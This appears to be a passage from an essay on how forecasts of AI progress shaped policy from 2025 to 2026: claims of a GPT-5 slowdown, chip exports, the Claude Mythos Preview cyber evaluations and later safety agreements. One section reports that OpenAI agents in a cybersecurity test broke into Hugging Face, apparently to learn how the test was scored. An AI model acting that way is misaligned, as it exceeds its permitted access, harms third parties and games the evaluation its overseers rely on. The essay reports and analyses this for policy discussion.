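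Both men made predictions for 2027 that will be easier to score. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed.

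## What claims of a slowdown did to preparation for risk

Governments must make decisions about AI long before anyone can score forecasts like Kokotajlo's and Erdil's. In the weeks after GPT-5's disappointing launch, two White House advisers said fears that very advanced AI would arrive soon had proved wrong.

### Two White House advisers

David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, posted his view of AI progress on X on August 9, 2025, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the whole post. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote, referring to the prediction that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. He argued that the top models instead had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept overtaking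 one another, and that models were developing different strengths. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

The rest of the post was more careful. Sacks praised the strong improvement in models and added that "this could change". He wanted several private companies to compete at the frontier and more of them to release open models. He feared that one dominant company might join with the state to censor people. He didn't propose dropping any particular safety rule.

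His evidence was about the gaps between companies, which are a poor measure of how fast they are advancing. Five companies can be level while all of them advance quickly. The evidence did show that no company had pulled away by August 2025, but the AI 2027 scenario had placed the decisive jump in 2027.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, went further, writing on X before September 9 that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Zvi (2025) replied that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year. But he complained that people used such claims to justify policies that made sense only if AGI was decades away, and that the only reason Krishnan had given so far was GPT-5. GPT-5's performance was in line with the existing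 trend, so it can't refute forecasts that extend that trend.

In August, Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* had warned that policymakers would pick up the story of a slowdown, and that people like Sacks might end up with "a false sense of security".

### Policies that came first

Most of the policies that fit this story predate GPT-5. On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded an order by President Biden that had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In July 2025, when he announced his AI Action Plan, Trump also called for a federal framework to override state AI laws.

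The same is true of the first big change in chip policy. In May 2025 Krishnan was still defending limits on selling advanced AI chips to China (TTNews, *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*). By mid-July, about three weeks before GPT-5, the government had decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip there again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). White House technology staff reportedly hadn't vetted Trump's August deal to allow exports in return for a share of the revenue, so their opinion of GPT-5 is unlikely to explain it.

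In December Trump approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. Commersant describes this as part of an effort, backed by Sacks, to challenge Chinese companies such as Huawei in their home market. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* argues that the decision rested on wrong data about China's own chipmaking, and the Council on Foreign Relations mentions reported lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. None of these explanations involves the pace of AI progress.

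People who believe AGI is far away can accept such chip sales more easily, because the chips then seem less important to national security. The launch may therefore have weakened resistance to policies that officials already favored, but there is no public evidence that it changed a decision.

The clearest link between a supposed slowdown and a policy comes from outside the government. On February 26, 2026, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, defended the H200 sales. It started from a point made by Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser and critic of the sales, that the right policy depends on whether AI is accelerating toward superintelligence or leveling off. It then argued that "AI scaling seems to have hit a wall", so under strict controls American companies would lose the world's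 biggest chip market for little benefit.

The commentary also pointed out that Chinese companies were building capable models on Chinese chips, a point that doesn't depend on the pace of progress. But its judgment about the pace was badly timed. Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour time horizon, had come out that month, and a much bigger shock came less than six weeks after the commentary.

### Claude Mythos Preview

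On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too good at hacking for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

To check whether this was marketing, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated the skill of finding flaws in software from the skill of exploiting known flaws to make software do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a computer security version of its capabilities index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extending the trend would have expected this level of skill around November 2026.

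Early comparisons made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 look about as good as Mythos Preview. Some used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others relied on nearly saturated benchmarks. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap.

The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. Across 21 organizations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so the rise may partly reflect people searching more. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

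Doubts about the danger were therefore reasonable. The British government's AI Security Institute called the model "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, but Quinn reports that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could seriously attack well-defended systems. After making a video that critics considered alarmist, Wiblin was "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

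Officials nevertheless reacted quickly. Sacks said on his podcast that Anthropic's warning was "more on the real side", according to Daily AI Bites. Axios reported that by early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. In June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

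The White House moved from "proven wrong" to plans for vetting in about eight months. A disappointing launch had reinforced the first position, and an alarming one prompted the second. The measured skills had been rising the whole time. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had already shown sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025. Mythos Preview would have surprised people who followed the trend too, but their forecasts would have been off by only a few months.

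### Dangerous in one field

Gary Marcus remained skeptical about language models in general but took the cyber risk seriously. Although ChatGPT couldn't reliably run a timer, he wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm".

Language models have uneven abilities. A person who can't time an egg is unlikely to be able to hack a web browser, but a language model's failure at the first task is almost no evidence about its skill at the second. Safety thresholds therefore refer to ability in a particular field. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and a model can cross one of them while still failing the car wash question.

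Attackers can also tolerate failures that would make a model useless at work, so the risk of misuse depends on whether a model can succeed once in several tries rather than every time. On one of AISI's simulated networks, called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done even once. A 30% success rate would be unacceptable for payroll software, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰), provided the failures didn't alert the defenders.

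The danger can also rise much faster than the underlying skill, because errors compound over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If an attack takes ten steps, raising a model's reliability on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing the attack from 11% to 60%. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox sees a "dangerous threshold effect" in that model, and compounding errors are one way it could arise.

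### The Hugging Face break-in, the accord and the British proposal

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". That year, OpenAI's agents were failing about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its own researchers gave them.

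On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The government and the companies agreed on dates in December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

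| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, some of the controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". That is a fair description of what happened at Hugging Face. But the companies have promised only to hire auditors by a certain date, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

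On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, also mentions another £500 million for testing AI and defending against cyberattacks.

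Burnham was acting on advice from AISI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which AISI's directors told Burnham that there were "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Both claims are about the state of safety research, and they would be worrying even if progress were slow.

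The statement also wrongly described AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Some forecasters had expected progress at least as fast.

### The cost of a late estimate

A simple calculation shows how far behind a person can fall by relying on old impressions. If a time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the true horizon is larger than the one the person assumes by this factor:

factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

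Over a 12-month lag, a doubling time of seven months means growth by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor is 2^3.33, or about 10.

| Age of the person's beliefs | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 102 times |

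METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 5.3 hours in November 2025. A year later, the best public models reached up to 27 hours. Someone still relying on the earlier estimate would have been too low by a factor of about five, although this comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

Preparation time makes the problem worse. Suppose a government decides to act when models reach an eight-hour horizon, and its safeguards take 18 months to set up. By the time they are ready, the horizon will be about 48 hours if it doubles every seven months, and 256 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the government also notices the eight-hour mark a year late, those figures become 156 hours and about 2,600. Growth may well slow before then, but the government can't count on it.

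The calculation shows how out of date a plan can become, including a plan to wait for clearer evidence, but its factors don't measure danger. A model with ten times the time horizon isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous, because harm also depends on which tasks it can do, who can use it, what they want and how good the defenses are. If an attack takes 40 hours of skilled work, a rise in the horizon from 12 minutes to two hours may hardly change the risk, while a rise from 20 hours to 200 could change it a great deal. Time horizons are also measured mostly on tidy software tasks, so they are a poor guide to risks such as biological weapons.

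The International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early, incomplete evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late for them to prepare. To ease the dilemma, the report discusses having governments and companies agree in advance on measures that take effect when tests reveal a particular ability, or requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

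According to Fox, the 2025 edition treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical, and the 2026 edition described real ones. A country that began building expertise only after reading the 2026 edition would have had a few months to do so before Mythos.

Britain had started earlier, founding AISI in November 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the decision looks like "a more shrewd bet with each passing day". AISI had measured models' hacking skills since 2023, so in April 2026 it could compare Mythos Preview's results with earlier ones that it couldn't have produced at short notice. But AISI still has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

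### The cost of an early estimate

Overestimating the pace also does harm, partly by eroding trust. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September, Zvi, who also expects rapid progress, put the true figure at about 40% and advised readers to give Anthropic's projections less weight. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, complains that people keep moving their AGI dates back and notes that a Metaculus forecast slipped from 2030 to 2033 in less than a year. One such change is a normal correction, but people who have heard several premature warnings may ignore a correct one.

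Expecting AGI soon can also draw attention away from present harms. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about those effects. In March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues similarly objected that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development focused on imagined future risks and neglected present harms, such as the exploitation of workers.

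Some present harms come from the failures themselves. The issue of Transformer that warned about complacency after GPT-5 also summarized a Reuters report about a Meta chatbot. The chatbot had invited a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man to New York, and he fell on the way and later died. It didn't need advanced abilities to contribute to his death. When a company is about to give a chatbot to vulnerable people, the chatbot's absurd mistakes are evidence of danger, whatever they show about the pace of progress.

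Precautions also cost money and restrict freedom. Stratfor warned that American limits on releasing models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. They think policies designed around superintelligence, such as restricting who may have powerful models, concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defenses that are useful whatever happens.

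Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption fits the evidence on ordinary office work better than their view of restrictions fits the case of Mythos. Hackers can use a model without waiting for slow organizations to adopt it. Anthropic's restriction also gave defenders time to fix their software, which is the kind of defense Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

How much an error about the pace of progress matters depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that fast progress would cause a loss of 20 units unless a government takes a precaution. If the precaution costs 1 unit, it is worth taking whenever the chance of fast progress is above 5% (1 ÷ 20). If it costs 8 units, the chance has to be above 40%. An official who lowers that chance from 50% to 25% after a disappointing launch should therefore drop the 8-unit precaution but keep the 1-unit one.

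Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, thinks that expecting AGI in 6 years rather than 15 makes little difference to most plans. But he thinks those plans should change substantially if a person's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%.

By this standard, claims of a slowdown were a poor reason to neglect testing, incident reporting or the repair of old software, which cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. The claims mattered more for costly measures such as chip controls, where the right decision depends on how fast AI is improving. A government can cancel an unnecessary audit, but decisions about chip controls can be hard to reverse because it can't easily recover chips it has allowed a company to sell.
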